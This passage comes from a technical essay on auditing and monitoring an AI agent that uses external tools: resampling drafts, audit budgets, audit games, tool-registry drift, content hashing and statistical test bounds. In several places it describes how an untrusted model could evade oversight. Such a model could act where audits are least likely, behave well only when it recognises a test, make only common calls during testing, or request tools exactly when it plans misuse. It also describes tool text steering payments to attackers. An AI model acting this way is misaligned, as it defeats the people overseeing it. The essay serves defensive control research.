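for all runs t and t′ in T: if task(t) = task(t′) and records(t) = records(t′), then payee(t) = payee(t′).

The records include the invoice and the company's data on its suppliers. The tool descriptions aren't part of the condition, so the payee must stay the same even if the descriptions differ between t and t′. It takes two runs to break this rule, because a single run's payee always equals itself. Clarkson and Schneider call a rule k-safety if any violation can be shown with at most k finite runs, and here k = 2.

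*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to agents. In its example, an assistant may reveal when its user is free but not why the user is busy. The assistant offers slot 10 in a run where a busy slot is an ordinary meeting, but slot 11 in a run where the same busy slot is a confidential interview. Each offer is acceptable alone, but together they show that the reason affected the offer. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks one run at a time cannot detect such a violation without sometimes flagging an acceptable run.

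Nine language models also reviewed the example as monitors. When they judged one action at a time, eight models approved every action in all 30 trials, and the ninth blocked at least one action in three trials. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the problem in all 30 trials, and Llama-4-Maverick flagged it in 17.

Monitors need a real second run to compare against. Xu told monitors to imagine how the assistant would have answered if the other customer's data had been different, and to compare that with its actual answer. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of clean cases they approved, was 50.4%, no better than guessing. It rose to 65.8% when they had a second answer that the system had really produced, and to 90.0% when they also had an explicit rule for comparing the answers.

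More replays helped further when the monitor compared only the requested detail, raising balanced accuracy from 88.4% with two replays to 99.3% with four and 99.8% with eight. Each detail had four possible values, so two replays of a leaking system showed the same value by chance a quarter of the time, while all eight almost never did. Xu tested mostly older models, and the leaks were simpler than a description that slightly shifts an agent's choices.

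Agents also choose partly at random, so two drafts can name different payees without any influence from the wording. The rule then has to compare probabilities:

Pr(payee = s | list 1) = Pr(payee = s | list 2) for every supplier s.

*HyperPCTL* (Ábrahám and Bonakdarpour, 2018) presents a formal language for rules of this type, which compare probabilities across separate runs. One pair of drafts no longer proves that such a rule was violated. Pandey and colleagues show that no finite number of samples can settle the question with certainty for every possible agent, so the company must rely on the sample sizes and error rates above.

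A comparison can also find a difference that doesn't matter. When Pandey and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked the reasons for busy slots, their first analysis found a statistically significant signal. The agent had offered the same slots in both conditions, but their program had been counting a word that happened to differ in the phrasing. The signal disappeared once they compared the slots. Deciding what counts as the same action matters as much here as it does for two drafts of a payment.

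Resampling has an advantage over comparing the company's past runs because the host can compare drafts in parallel and hold all of them. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* distinguishes systems that produce runs in parallel from those that produce them one session at a time. When runs come one session at a time, the earlier payment has already gone out by the time the later one reveals a problem.

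### When outside text should affect the action

Agents often need outside information to do what the user wants. Ahad and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to pay Alice without giving her account number. The agent finds the number with a banking tool, so the payment depends on the tool's output, as it should. Text from a tool could also lead the agent to pay Mallory, which the user didn't ask for. A test that detects only dependence on outside text would flag both payments.

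Ahad and colleagues measured this with a score based on one way of varying the context, which removes the user's request and each piece of outside text in turn and estimates how much each supports the proposed action. The more of the support comes from outside text, the more the action looks like the result of an attack. They built 24 pairs of cases. Both cases in a pair had the same action, effect and user permission, but in one the user supplied a necessary value, such as an account number, and in the other a legitimate tool supplied it.

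With both scoring models, all 24 actions looked more like attacks when the value came from the tool instead of the user. Unauthorised actions still looked more like attacks, on average, than authorised ones that relied on a tool. But moving the value from the user to the tool changed the score more, on average, than replacing the authorised action with an unauthorised one. When Ahad and colleagues set the threshold so that it flagged no authorised actions, it caught 12 of 48 unauthorised actions with one model's scores and 18 of 48 with the other's.

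They also tested AttriGuard, a safeguard that compares a proposed call with a reference call generated after weakening the influence of outside text. If the two match exactly, the call passes automatically. Otherwise, it may go to a further review. AttriGuard automatically passed 57.5% of unauthorised calls and 29.2% of authorised ones. The review was stricter with unauthorised calls, but fewer of them reached it, and overall there was no clear difference in how often AttriGuard blocked the two kinds. It did better in complete runs on 14 tasks with conflicting outside text, where the unauthorised outcome occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and in 2 of 70 with it.

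The results are evidence against any protocol that treats a changed draft as proof of harm or an unchanged one as permission. They are weaker evidence against the rule about payees, because that rule holds the invoice and supplier records fixed and varies only the tool descriptions. A payment should change if the account number on the invoice changes, but not because a supplier describes its tool as "recommended". Pandey and colleagues make the same distinction in their rule, which requires two runs to agree only if everything the agent's purpose allows it to use is the same in both.

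The line is harder to draw when a tool's description contains facts the agent needs, such as the currencies the tool accepts. Someone has to separate these facts from the persuasion, which may take a lot of judgement.

### Tools that act, results that change and the cost of drafts

A draft is only text until the host executes it, so the company can safely sample ten versions of the next call. Comparing whole runs is harder, because the agent needs a result from each call before it can write the next one. If the host executes `settle_invoice` in ten runs, it may pay the invoice ten times. Yagubyan mentions duplicate emails as a similar risk of rerunning an agent. Some tools have labels that mark a call as safe to repeat, but the supplier provides these labels.

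The company could replace the tools with simulated copies, but it can't build an accurate copy of a tool whose code it has never seen. It could also stop each run at the first call that changes anything, but it would then miss differences that appear only later. In Yagubyan's study, 60% of first divergences between two runs came in the first two steps and 40% came later.

Real tools can also return different results from one draft to the next. If a new transaction arrives between two lookups, the drafts may correctly name different amounts. Yagubyan's tools couldn't vary in this way, and the study acknowledges that agents may be less consistent with real ones. The host can record each result once and give every draft the same copy. This removes the irrelevant variation, but every draft then shares any error in the recorded result. The host should also check that the tool list's hash is the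 same for all drafts from the "original" list, in case the supplier changes a description partway through.

Resampling also uses many tokens. Suppose the agent's input is 11,700 tokens long, as in the developers' reports quoted earlier, and the company draws ten drafts from each of four lists: the original, a reordered one, one with neutral descriptions and one with a tool removed. Testing a single payment would then take 468,000 input tokens. Testing the 100 most suspicious runs a day would take about 47 million, and testing all 10,000 would take 4.7 billion. Testing only the suspicious runs would, as with the metadata, miss harmful payments that look routine. The host can save many of these tokens if it processes each list once and draws all ten drafts from it.

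The number of possible lists also grows quickly. With 15 tools, there are 15 ways to remove one, 105 ways to remove two, and more than a trillion ways to order all 15. The company can try only a small fraction of these lists, so it could easily miss two descriptions that mislead the agent only in combination.

The company would need fewer drafts if it tested each new tool list once, on a fixed set of typical tasks, instead of testing every payment. With 50 tasks, 17 lists (the original, a neutral one and 15 with one tool missing) and ten drafts for each combination of task and list, it would need 8,500 drafts, compared with 400,000 a day for testing every run with four lists. The results would apply only to tasks like those 50, and the company would have to repeat the test whenever the invoice firm revised a description.

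## How far an audit budget reaches when tools keep changing

Whenever a supplier revises a tool, someone has to notice and judge the change. The company can therefore use its audit budget to check what the agent did in a run, or to check what a tool can do and whether its action class is still right. An audit of a run covers only that run, while an audit of a tool helps with every later run that uses the tool, until the tool changes.

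### Random audits of runs

Suppose the company audits a random share b of its runs, and m of the runs are harmful. Each harmful run escapes the audit with probability 1 − b. If the company chooses runs independently, all m escape with probability (1 − b)ᵐ, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − b)ᵐ.

If the company audits 5% of its runs, or about 500 a day, and 14 are harmful, the chance of auditing at least one harmful run is about 51%. The chance reaches 95% only with 59 harmful runs. If the model misbehaves only once, the chance is 5%, and any money has probably left the account by the time the reviewer sees the payment.

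The formula assumes that reviewers recognise harm when they see it. If they recognise it 80% of the time, b effectively falls from 5% to 4%, and the chance of catching at least one of 14 harmful runs drops to about 44%. Reviewers who don't know that `settle_invoice` can move money will do worse on runs that use it.

Nothing else in the formula depends on the tools. A random sample includes runs that use a newly added tool at the same rate as other runs, and it doesn't rely on the monitor to classify anything.

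The company can also sample some runs more heavily. If 200 of the 10,000 daily runs use the invoice server, it could audit all 200 and apply the other 300 audits to the remaining 9,800. Any harmful run through the invoice server would then reach a reviewer, while the chance of a reviewer seeing a harmful run elsewhere would fall from 5% to about 3%.

### When nearly all flags are false

Using a monitor to choose which runs to audit can work better than choosing at random, and how much better depends on how rare harmful runs are. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 daily runs are harmful, and the monitor performs like the rules that Kekatos and colleagues tested on AgentDojo. Those rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of benign runs.

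| | Runs | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 7 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 2,927 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,934 |

Only about one flag in 420 is right. In general, if a share π of runs is harmful, D is the detection rate and F is the benign firing rate, Bayes' theorem gives

P(harmful | flagged) = πD / (πD + (1 − π)F).

People tend to overlook π when they estimate this probability, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), applied the formula to programs that look for break-ins in computer logs. His example is a small network with 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be right. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% are right. Axelsson also cites research on power stations and other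 plants suggesting that most operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

Catching more harmful runs would barely help the accounts agent's reviewers. Catching all ten would raise the number of correct flags from 7 to 10, but the reviewers would still have 2,927 false ones to check. The share of benign runs flagged would have to fall from 29.3% to about 0.07% for half of the flags to be correct.

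The flags are still useful for choosing a sample. If the company spends its 500 audits on randomly chosen flagged runs, it has about a 72% chance of catching at least one of the ten harmful runs, compared with 40% if it samples from all runs. But this approach never audits harmful runs that the monitor doesn't flag, and a new tool that fits none of the monitor's classes could produce many of those. Moving 100 of the 500 audits to unflagged runs lowers the chance of catching a harmful run to about 65%, but any run could then be audited.

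Newer detectors also raise mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, trained a detector on how often each tool appears in a run and on features such as the run's length. Its AUC was 0.879, but if 2% of runs were attacks, it would raise 12.2 false alerts for every correct one. At 0.1%, the rate assumed for the accounts agent, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. At the 2% attack rate, the share of correct alerts ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on how many of the harmless runs were of a kind chosen to be hard to tell from attacks.

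New tools can increase false alarms. Abbasi and colleagues hid tool names from the trained detector so that it treated those tools as unknown. It flagged 19.2% of harmless runs with every tool known and 65.7% with none known. For the accounts agent's 9,990 harmless runs a day, false alarms would rise from about 1,900 to about 6,600. The rate for a second detector, which reads the sequence of tools, rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. But when that detector was trained with some tool names hidden at random, its rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%, so much of the problem came from the training. The runs were synthetic and the attacks came from outsiders who planted text, so the figures may not apply to an untrusted model.

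Selective review by a language model can stretch the budget further, but it also misses more. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) used rules to choose which actions a model would review. Token use fell by 69%, and detection fell from 81.5% to 72.8%.

### Audit games and the missing target

An untrusted model may know how the company chooses what to audit, and it may act where audits are least likely. Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, studied this problem with hospitals in mind, where an employee might look up patients' records without a good reason. A defender has n targets and can inspect one of them. It chooses probabilities p₁, …, pₙ that add up to 1, and a penalty x between 0 and 1 for anyone it catches. The adversary learns these choices and then attacks the target that suits it best. Its expected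 payoff from attacking target i is

pᵢ(Aᵢ − x) + (1 − pᵢ)Uᵢ,

where Aᵢ is its payoff if the defender inspects the target and Uᵢ is its larger payoff if the defender doesn't. The defender also pays a cost for setting a high penalty, since heavy fines can make a workplace unpleasant.

Suppose the company can inspect either payments or changes to supplier records. An undetected attack is worth 10 to the adversary on payments and 5 on records, and a detected attack is worth nothing. The company loses whatever the adversary gains. It should inspect payments two-thirds of the time and records one-third of the time. Either attack is then worth 3.3 on average, so the adversary gains nothing by switching between them.

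The invoice server's `settle_invoice` then becomes available, and an undetected attack through it is worth 8. If the company leaves the tool off the list, it never inspects it, and the adversary can expect the full 8. A higher penalty wouldn't help, because the penalty applies only to attacks that an inspection finds. If the company adds the tool to the list and recalculates, it inspects payments 53% of the time, `settle_invoice` 41% and records 6%, and the adversary's highest expected payoff falls to 4.7.

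A target missing from the list doesn't always matter. If an attack through the new tool were worth only 2, the adversary would still do better with payments or records. But the company can't know the attack is worth so little without estimating what the tool can do, and it would have needed the same estimate to put the tool on the list.

Blocki and colleagues' algorithm for finding the best inspection probabilities takes the list of targets as an input, so it can't detect that a target is missing. The company can add a catch-all target for "any tool without a current review" and reserve some inspections for it. This works for tools with new names, which the host can detect, but not for a familiar tool whose code has changed.

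*Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) extends the model to several inspections and allows for inspectors who can't audit every target, noting that a human auditor may lack the expertise or authority for some. New tools make a lack of expertise more likely, since few people will know how one of the invoice firm's tools works in its first week.

Audit game theory fits tools better than it fits flagged runs. *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack* (2019) objects that audit games assume the attacker knows the exact set of targets in advance, whereas nobody can predict which false alarms a monitor will raise on a given day. The assumption is reasonable for tools because the model reads the whole tool list before it acts, so it may know about a new target before the company's auditors do.

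### How fast a registry changes

To plan tool audits, the company needs to know how often tools change. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) has the longest record of this. It reconstructs 120 snapshots of the official Model Context Protocol registry over 88.6 days, from the end of April to the end of July 2026. The snapshots cover 19,099 servers, and the registry grew from 3,510 to 18,966 entries in that time. Bharti compared hashes of each server's full record across snapshots and, separately, hashes of its description.

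Within 30 days, 11.9% of records and 3.3% of descriptions changed. The rate for records seems fairly stable, at 11.4%, 11.9% and 12.3% in three separate 30-day periods.

On a typical day, about 1.47% of records changed. If those changes were spread randomly across servers, 35.8% of servers would change within 30 days, three times the actual share. This is because the same servers change repeatedly. Three-quarters never changed during the study, and the most active 5% accounted for 61% of all changes.

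The number of servers that change also understates the audit workload, because it counts a server once however often it changes and leaves out servers that arrive during the period. In the last 30 days of the study, the registry had 38.7 description changes a day, while an estimate from the 3.3% figure would have been about 20 a day.

These descriptions summarise a whole server in at most 100 characters for someone browsing the registry. Agents instead read each tool's description and schema, and a supplier can rewrite all of those without touching the registry entry. The study therefore shows how change is spread across servers, but not how often tool metadata changes.

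*MCPEvol-Bench* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the version histories of 515 servers to compare each server's original tools with its latest version. Suppliers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped another 22.1%. The histories cover different lengths of time, so these figures don't give a monthly rate, but they suggest that an audit of a server's original tools will eventually be wrong about more than half of those tools.

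### Why past change is a weak guide

Since a few servers produce most of the changes, it seems sensible to keep re-auditing those. Bharti tested this by ranking servers by how often they changed in the first 44 or 60 days, choosing the top 5%, and counting how many of the servers that changed later were in that group.

| What changed later | Share caught, among servers already seen | Share caught, among all servers |
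|---|---|---|
| Any part of the record | 26–29% | 13–17% |
| The description | 19–22% | 9–12% |

Among servers whose descriptions changed, the ranking caught about 20% of those previously seen and about 10% overall. A random 5% sample would have caught about 5% of the previously seen ones, so the ranking helped.

Past changes helped predict later ones. Among servers present in both halves of the study, 13.8% of those whose description had changed in the first half changed it again in the second, compared with 2.8% of the rest. But only 613 of 12,193 servers had changed their description in the first 44 days. A 5% budget covers 609 audits, enough for nearly all of them. Once all 613 have been audited, any further audits go to servers chosen by an arbitrary tie-break.

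The ranking leaves out servers that join after it is made, because they have no history. About half of the servers that changed later were in this group. New servers also change more often than older ones. Among 5,594 new servers that Bharti could follow for ten weeks, description changes fell from 3.6 per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 0.7 in the tenth. Ranking by changes per observation, which is fairer to younger servers, didn't improve the results.

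Even an operator who knew every tool's rate of change could waste audits by matching them too closely to those rates. Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness* (2000), studied how a search engine should revisit web pages that change at random. If a page changes λ times a month on average and the engine checks it f times a month at regular intervals, the engine's copy is up to date for a fraction (1 − e⁻ʳ)/r of the time, where r = λ/f.

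Suppose one tool changes nine times a month and another changes once, and the company can make ten checks a month. Splitting the checks equally keeps its information current 46% of the time for the first tool and 91% for the second, an average of 69%. Splitting them in proportion to the rates of change, nine and one, gives 63% for both. The first tool changes so often that the results of extra checks soon go out of date. According to lecture slides from Duke University, equal checks beat proportional ones for any mix of rates, provided that changes arrive independently and at a steady average rate. This result concerns keeping information current, not preventing harm, so a payment tool may deserve more checks than a weather tool that changes just as often.

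### Tying approval to the text

The host doesn't have to guess which definitions have changed, because it receives them. Content binding uses this by tying each approval to a hash of the exact text approved. Whenever the host fetches a tool list, it can run a check like this:

```python
def check_tools(tools):
    for tool in tools:
        h = sha256(canonical(tool)).hexdigest()
        if approved.get(tool.id) != h:
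            hold(tool)             # the agent can't call it yet
            audit_queue.append((tool, h))
```

A new tool has no approved hash, so the host holds it as well. This covers the arrivals that a ranking by history misses.

The function `canonical` writes each definition in a standard form, so that trivial differences don't change the hash. Bharti's first check of the stored verdicts from a scanner that reviews registry descriptions found 781 apparent mismatches. Of these, 34 were false, because one program had removed extra spaces before hashing and the other hadn't.

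The remaining 747 verdicts, 4% of the total, concerned text that the registry no longer published. Only 13 had passed their expiry date, so a time limit on approvals would have caught few of them. About half had been wrong from the start, because the scanner was reading an old copy of the registry. Bharti, who runs the scanner as a commercial service, recommends content binding with a periodic check of the whole registry. Bharti has released the registry data on which this recommendation is based, but not the verdicts.

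The main drawback of content binding is that harmless edits often need a new approval. *SchemaCaps* (2026) counted 2,004 re-approvals for existing tools in the updates it examined, 807 of them for changes to a description or title alone. Hashing only the input schema would have avoided those 807, but it would also miss some edits that matter, because a description can change which tool an agent calls, as the experiments on tool choice showed.

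To reduce the number of reviews, *SchemaCaps* proposes requiring approval only when a new schema widens what a call can do. The paper acknowledges that a tool's behaviour could then change without review if its schema stayed the same or became narrower. Binding the whole definition would at least prompt a review whenever the text changed.

*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to Model Context Protocol systems, reports that the protocol has no built-in check that a tool's definition is unchanged, so whoever builds the host has to add one. *SchemaCaps* found that one host, VS Code's agent mode, stores approvals by tool name, so an approval still applies after the tool's definition changes. The security scanner mcp-scan hashed only the tool's description and gave no warning when only the schema became wider.

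### Code that changes under the same text

Content binding can't detect a change that doesn't alter the text. Tools' descriptions often don't match their code already, and a description that was accurate when the company approved the tool can become inaccurate without the hash changing.

Fixing a tool's version number doesn't stop its behavior from changing. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, recorded how 59 tools from 16 public servers responded to a set of inputs, then sent the same inputs eleven more times over eleven weeks. The version numbers stayed the same, but seven tools' responses changed by more than their normal variation. None of these changes is evidence of malice. Three of the seven were weather tools, whose responses changed with the weather. A fourth, which recommends pages of documentation, drifted further from its original answers until day 55, when the difference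 reached the maximum of the scale. The other three changed after the same versions of their servers were reinstalled. Those servers allow a range of versions of a library they depend on, and the newly installed version worded its error messages differently.

If the company runs a server on its own computers, it can tie its approval to the code as well. The design in *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) records hashes of a tool's code and its dependencies when the company registers it, recomputes them at every call, and stops the call if they differ. That would have caught a changed library. But a match proves only where the code came from, not what it does with the data it receives, as *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) points out about signed software releases. The company can't run this check when the invoice firm runs the server, because it has no code to hash.

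The host can still test a tool's behaviour by repeating recorded inputs, as Chen and colleagues did. In one experiment, they replaced some tools with altered versions that had identical text. Without any check, agents received wrong values in 15 of 16 tasks. When the host first repeated up to 512 recorded inputs for each tool and compared the responses, the number fell to 9. All the remaining errors came from two tools whose recorded inputs never triggered the altered behaviour.

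This method can detect changes only in what a tool returns. `settle_invoice` could start sending a copy of each invoice to another firm without changing its responses. The company also can't send 512 test calls to a tool that pays invoices unless the supplier offers a test version.

### Five policies on one budget

To compare the policies, suppose a larger operator has 1,000 approved external tools and enough staff to audit 50 of them at the end of each month. The text of 40 tools changes in a month, roughly in line with the rate for registry descriptions, and 20 of those 40 are too new to appear in a ranking. Another ten tools change their code but not their text, a number chosen only for illustration. The table gives averages.

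| Policy | Text changes audited, of 40 | Code-only changes audited, of 10 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tools at random | 2 | 0.5 | Most changes, with no limit on the delay |
| The 50 with the most past changes | 4 | Unknown | New tools and first-time changes |
| Tools whose hash changed | 40 | 0 | Code that changes under the same text |
| A sweep through all tools, 50 a month | 2 | 0.5 | Recent changes, for up to 20 months |
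| Changed hashes, then a sweep with the other 10 audits | 40 | 0.1 | Code-only changes, for up to 100 months |

Random choice and the sweep look the same over one month, but after 20 months the sweep has covered every tool, while random choice has missed about 36% of them. The ranking's figure of 4 comes from applying Bharti's 20% to the 20 older tools. The ranking's result for code-only changes is unknown because no study has tested whether tools whose text changes often also have more code changes.

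Auditing only the tools whose hashes have changed catches every text change and takes fewer than 50 audits in an average month. But the workload is uneven. If one supplier revises all 60 of its tools in a single release, the queue exceeds the month's budget, and agents lose those tools until someone has read the new definitions. That puts pressure on reviewers to approve changes without reading them closely. A sweep takes the same number of audits every month. For the whole registry in Bharti's study, a weekly sweep would take about 2,700 checks a day and a monthly one about 630.

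*A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025), a paper on search engines, offers a way to combine the two. It separates page changes that come with a signal from those that don't, and also allows for false signals. For tools, a new hash is the signal, and it is a false signal if a harmless rewording caused it. A change to the code alone produces no signal, so only changes of this kind have to wait for the sweep. If they happen to a tool at an average rate of α a month, the chance of at least one within t months of an audit is 1 − e^(−αt).

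In the example, α is 0.01. When a sweep returns to a tool after 20 months, there is an 18% chance that the tool's code has changed unnoticed. After 100 months the chance is 63%, so the ten audits left over from the hash policy are far too few for 1,000 tools.

A slow sweep also misses tools that come and go. *Exposed by Design* (2026) found 464 working servers in one scan of the internet, and 193 of them (41.6%) were absent three days later. Liu and colleagues tested remotely hosted servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks. This matters less to an operator that approves each server before connecting it, but an auditor still can't test a server that is down when its test is due.

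The operator can get more from the ten spare audits by limiting the sweep to tools that could do serious damage. If 60 of the 1,000 tools can move money or delete records, ten audits a month cover each one twice a year, and the chance of an unnoticed code change before the next audit falls to about 6%. But the operator has to know which 60 to audit, and a tool that gains the ability to make payments through a code-only change won't be on the list.

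## What a test with known tools shows about unknown ones

Audits check runs and tools one at a time, but the company has also tested its protocol as a whole. Before the launch, it planted harmful payments in runs with the original twelve tools and counted how many the monitor missed. If that result still held after the company connected the invoice server, new tools would need far fewer audits. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) cautions that a safety claim is only as sound as the evaluation behind it. For an agent with external tools, the claim also depends on how closely the evaluation resembles a deployment that keeps changing.

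### The argument from test to deployment

The company's reasoning has three premises and a conclusion:

1. With a certain set of tools, the protocol's measured failure rate was below some bound.
2. The test included the worst behaviour that the model could choose with those tools.
3. In deployment the agent has the same tools and does the same kinds of task.
4. The failure rate in deployment is therefore below the same bound, however the model behaves.

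Let r(s, T) be the probability that the protocol lets harm through in a run where the model follows strategy s with tool set T. The test used strategy s₀ and tool set T₀ and gave the bound r(s₀, T₀) ≤ B. The second premise is that r(s, T₀) ≤ r(s₀, T₀) for every strategy s open to the model. This premise makes the conclusion useful for an untrusted model, because the company doesn't have to assume that the model will behave as it did in the test.

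The first premise can be false. If the test included an external tool and the supplier revised it during the test, the trials cover two tool sets and the bound applies to neither. Saving a hash of the tool list with each trial would reveal a change to the list's text.

The second premise is hard to establish even for a fixed set of tools. Testers can show that they tried many strategies, but not that they found the worst one. Ordinary test data may also fail to distinguish a good check from a bad one. Kekatos and colleagues compared two versions of their recipient check that gave identical results on the recorded runs, and only a test against an adversary showed that one was unreliable.

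Adding tools can't lower a protocol's worst-case failure rate if the protocol treats calls to the old tools as before. A model with fifteen tools can ignore three of them and follow any strategy it had with twelve. A test with the original twelve doesn't show how much the new tools could raise the rate, because none of its trials included a call to them.

Connecting the invoice server makes the third premise false. But even if the tools stay the same, a model may behave differently in testing and in deployment. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the evaluation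 changed its success rate substantially, in one direction if the stated purpose was correct and in the other if it was incorrect.

For these models the gap is reassuring, since the tests made them look worse than they were in use. An untrusted model could produce the opposite gap by behaving well only when it recognises what a test is about. A company with only the test results can't tell which gap it has.

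### What 300 clean trials establish

Suppose the company runs 300 independent trials and the protocol fails in none of them. If the true failure rate is r, the probability of this result is

(1 − r)³⁰⁰,

which falls to 5% when r is 0.99%. The company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. For n trials without a failure the bound is roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A single failure in 300 would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

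The meaning of the 1% depends on what the company counts as a trial. If the trials are ordinary runs, a 1% failure rate still allows 100 failures in the accounts agent's 10,000 daily runs. The company would need about 30,000 trials without a failure to show that the agent fails less than once a day. A model that attempts something harmful in one run out of 10,000 would have a 97% chance of attempting nothing harmful during the test.

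The company can plant a harmful payment in every trial instead of waiting for the model to misbehave. If the monitor catches all 300, it misses fewer than about 1% of such payments, however often the model attempts them. But this bound applies only to payments like the planted ones. If the planted payments all went through `send_money`, the result doesn't show how often the monitor would miss harmful payments made through `settle_invoice`.

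The bound also assumes that the trials are independent. Testers often repeat a small number of tasks, so 300 trials might consist of ten attempts at each of 30 tasks. If the outcome depends entirely on the task, the ten attempts always agree, so the company effectively has 30 trials and the bound is 9.5%.

The company could try to rescue the old bound by allowing for the runs that the new tools affect. Let w be their share of all runs. The company knows nothing about the failure rate in those runs, so it has to allow for 100%. If the old bound B still covers the rest, the overall rate is at most

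(1 − w)B + w.

If B is 1% and 2% of runs use the invoice server, this comes to just under 3%. The company might accept that for low-stakes work, but it has no guarantee for the 200 daily runs that use the server.

The calculation also assumes that the server affects only the runs that call it. But the server's tool definitions can influence runs that never call it. If the definitions appear in every run, w is 1 and the bound is 100%. The host can keep w small by including the invoice tools only in runs that need them. The company's software should decide which runs those are, because an untrusted model making that decision could request the tools exactly when it planned to misuse them.

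### Estimating what the test left out

The test's log also contains some evidence about what the test missed. Good published a method for estimating this in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), and credited the central idea to Alan Turing. The Good–Turing estimate was meant for problems such as estimating how many of a region's animals belong to species a naturalist hasn't yet caught.

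For an agent, the company sorts the n calls in its log into types and counts the types that occur exactly once. If there are N₁ of these, the estimated probability that the next call will be of a new type is

N₁ / n.

With 1,000 calls and 30 types seen exactly once, the estimate is 3%.

This works because a call in the log is new relative to the other 999 only if its type occurred once, which is true of 30 of the 1,000 calls. So 3% of the calls would have been new to someone who had seen all the others. The next call will be compared with 1,000 earlier calls instead of 999, so its chance of being new is about the same. If another 20 types occurred exactly twice, the standard error of this estimate would be about 0.8 percentage points.

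The estimate depends heavily on what counts as a type. If the company sorts calls by tool name, all twelve tools probably appear many times in the log, so N₁ is zero and the estimated chance of a new type is also zero. If it sorts payments by recipient, 30 suppliers might each have received one payment, and the estimate would be 3%. The company should choose types narrow enough that two calls of the same type rarely need different treatment. Otherwise, the estimate could be low only because the types are broad.

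Good's method assumes that each call is a random draw from the same distribution. Connecting the invoice server changes that distribution but not the log, so the estimate would be 3% both just before and just after the connection, even if the next task required one of the new tools. No calculation on the old log can correct this, because the log would be the same if the company had never connected the server.

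An untrusted model could also break the assumption by choosing its calls strategically. It could make only common calls during the test, which keeps N₁ low, and save a new kind of call for a run where it matters. The estimate measures how often new types appear, not how harmful they are. If it gives a 3% chance of a new type of call, that call could be a payment to a new supplier or the deletion of the accounts.

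The method is still useful for work on a stable set of tools. It can help the company estimate how many unfamiliar calls its reviewers will see in a day, assuming the model isn't choosing its calls to mislead them. A high value before launch is also a warning that even routine work will often go beyond what the test covered.

### One monitor on four sets of tasks

Kekatos and colleagues replayed five monitoring rules on AgentDojo's recorded runs, and the results show how much a monitor's performance can change when the tools change. On average, the rules flagged 70.1% of successful attacks and 29.3% of benign runs, but these averages combine four sets of tasks, each with its own tools. The agent's model was GPT-4o in all the runs.

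| Tasks | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 97.4% | 79.2% | 18.2 points |
| Slack messaging | 63.9% | 15.4% | 48.5 points |
| Office work | 62.9% | 21.7% | 41.2 points |
| Travel | 16.5% | 11.1% | 5.4 points |

On the banking tasks, these rules catch almost every attack but disrupt most ordinary work, while on the travel tasks they miss most attacks and seldom disrupt ordinary work. Testing on only one of these sets of tasks would therefore give a badly wrong idea of how the rules perform on the other.

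The difference in false alarms is too large to be due to chance, even though the benign samples are small. The rules flagged 19 of 24 benign banking runs and 3 of 27 benign travel runs, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 60% to 91% and 4% to 28%. The tasks explain the difference much better, because the rules flag every risky action in these runs, and both attackers and users want a banking agent to move money. Few travel tasks involve payments or sending data out, so the rules have little to flag.

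The average is no safer to apply elsewhere, because it depends on how many runs of each kind the collection contains. The accounts agent's work is closest to banking, and at the banking rate the rules would flag about 7,900 of its 9,990 harmless daily runs, compared with 2,927 at the average rate.

One of the five rules never fired. It covers actions that disable a protection, and none of the four sets contains a tool that does this. The rule's lack of false alarms therefore doesn't show how it would behave if a new server offered such a tool.

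The agent's model also affects the results. Across the 22 models in the collection, detection ranged from 48.4% to 91.7%, and the benign firing rate from 16.7% to 34.8%. The difference between banking and travel is larger than either range.

How often the rules gave early warning also varied between collections. In AgentDojo, they fired before the final harmful call in 52.4% of successful attacks, which would give an overseer a chance to step in. In STAC, whose chains look harmless until their last step, they did so in only 11.8%. The low rate is largely a result of STAC's design, but an untrusted model could design its actions in the same way.

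The explanation of the results carries over between these sets. Someone who knew that the rules react to risky classes of action and had read the list of travel tools could have predicted that the rules would rarely be triggered there. The company can make the same kind of prediction about the invoice server, but only once it knows what the server's tools do.

### The same difficulty in network intrusion detection

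Network security specialists ran into this problem long before agents used tools. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why network operators so rarely used machine-learning detectors that had done well in published tests. These detectors learn what normal traffic looks like and flag anything that differs, in the hope of catching attacks that nobody has seen before.

The title refers to the closed-world assumption, which treats the known examples as complete and everything else as belonging to the opposite class. Sommer and Paxson argue that this assumption doesn't hold for real networks, and that machine learning is much better at recognising things similar to its examples than at judging things unlike any of them. A spam filter does well partly because its makers can give it plenty of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas a detector of new attacks has, by definition,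 no examples of those attacks to learn from.

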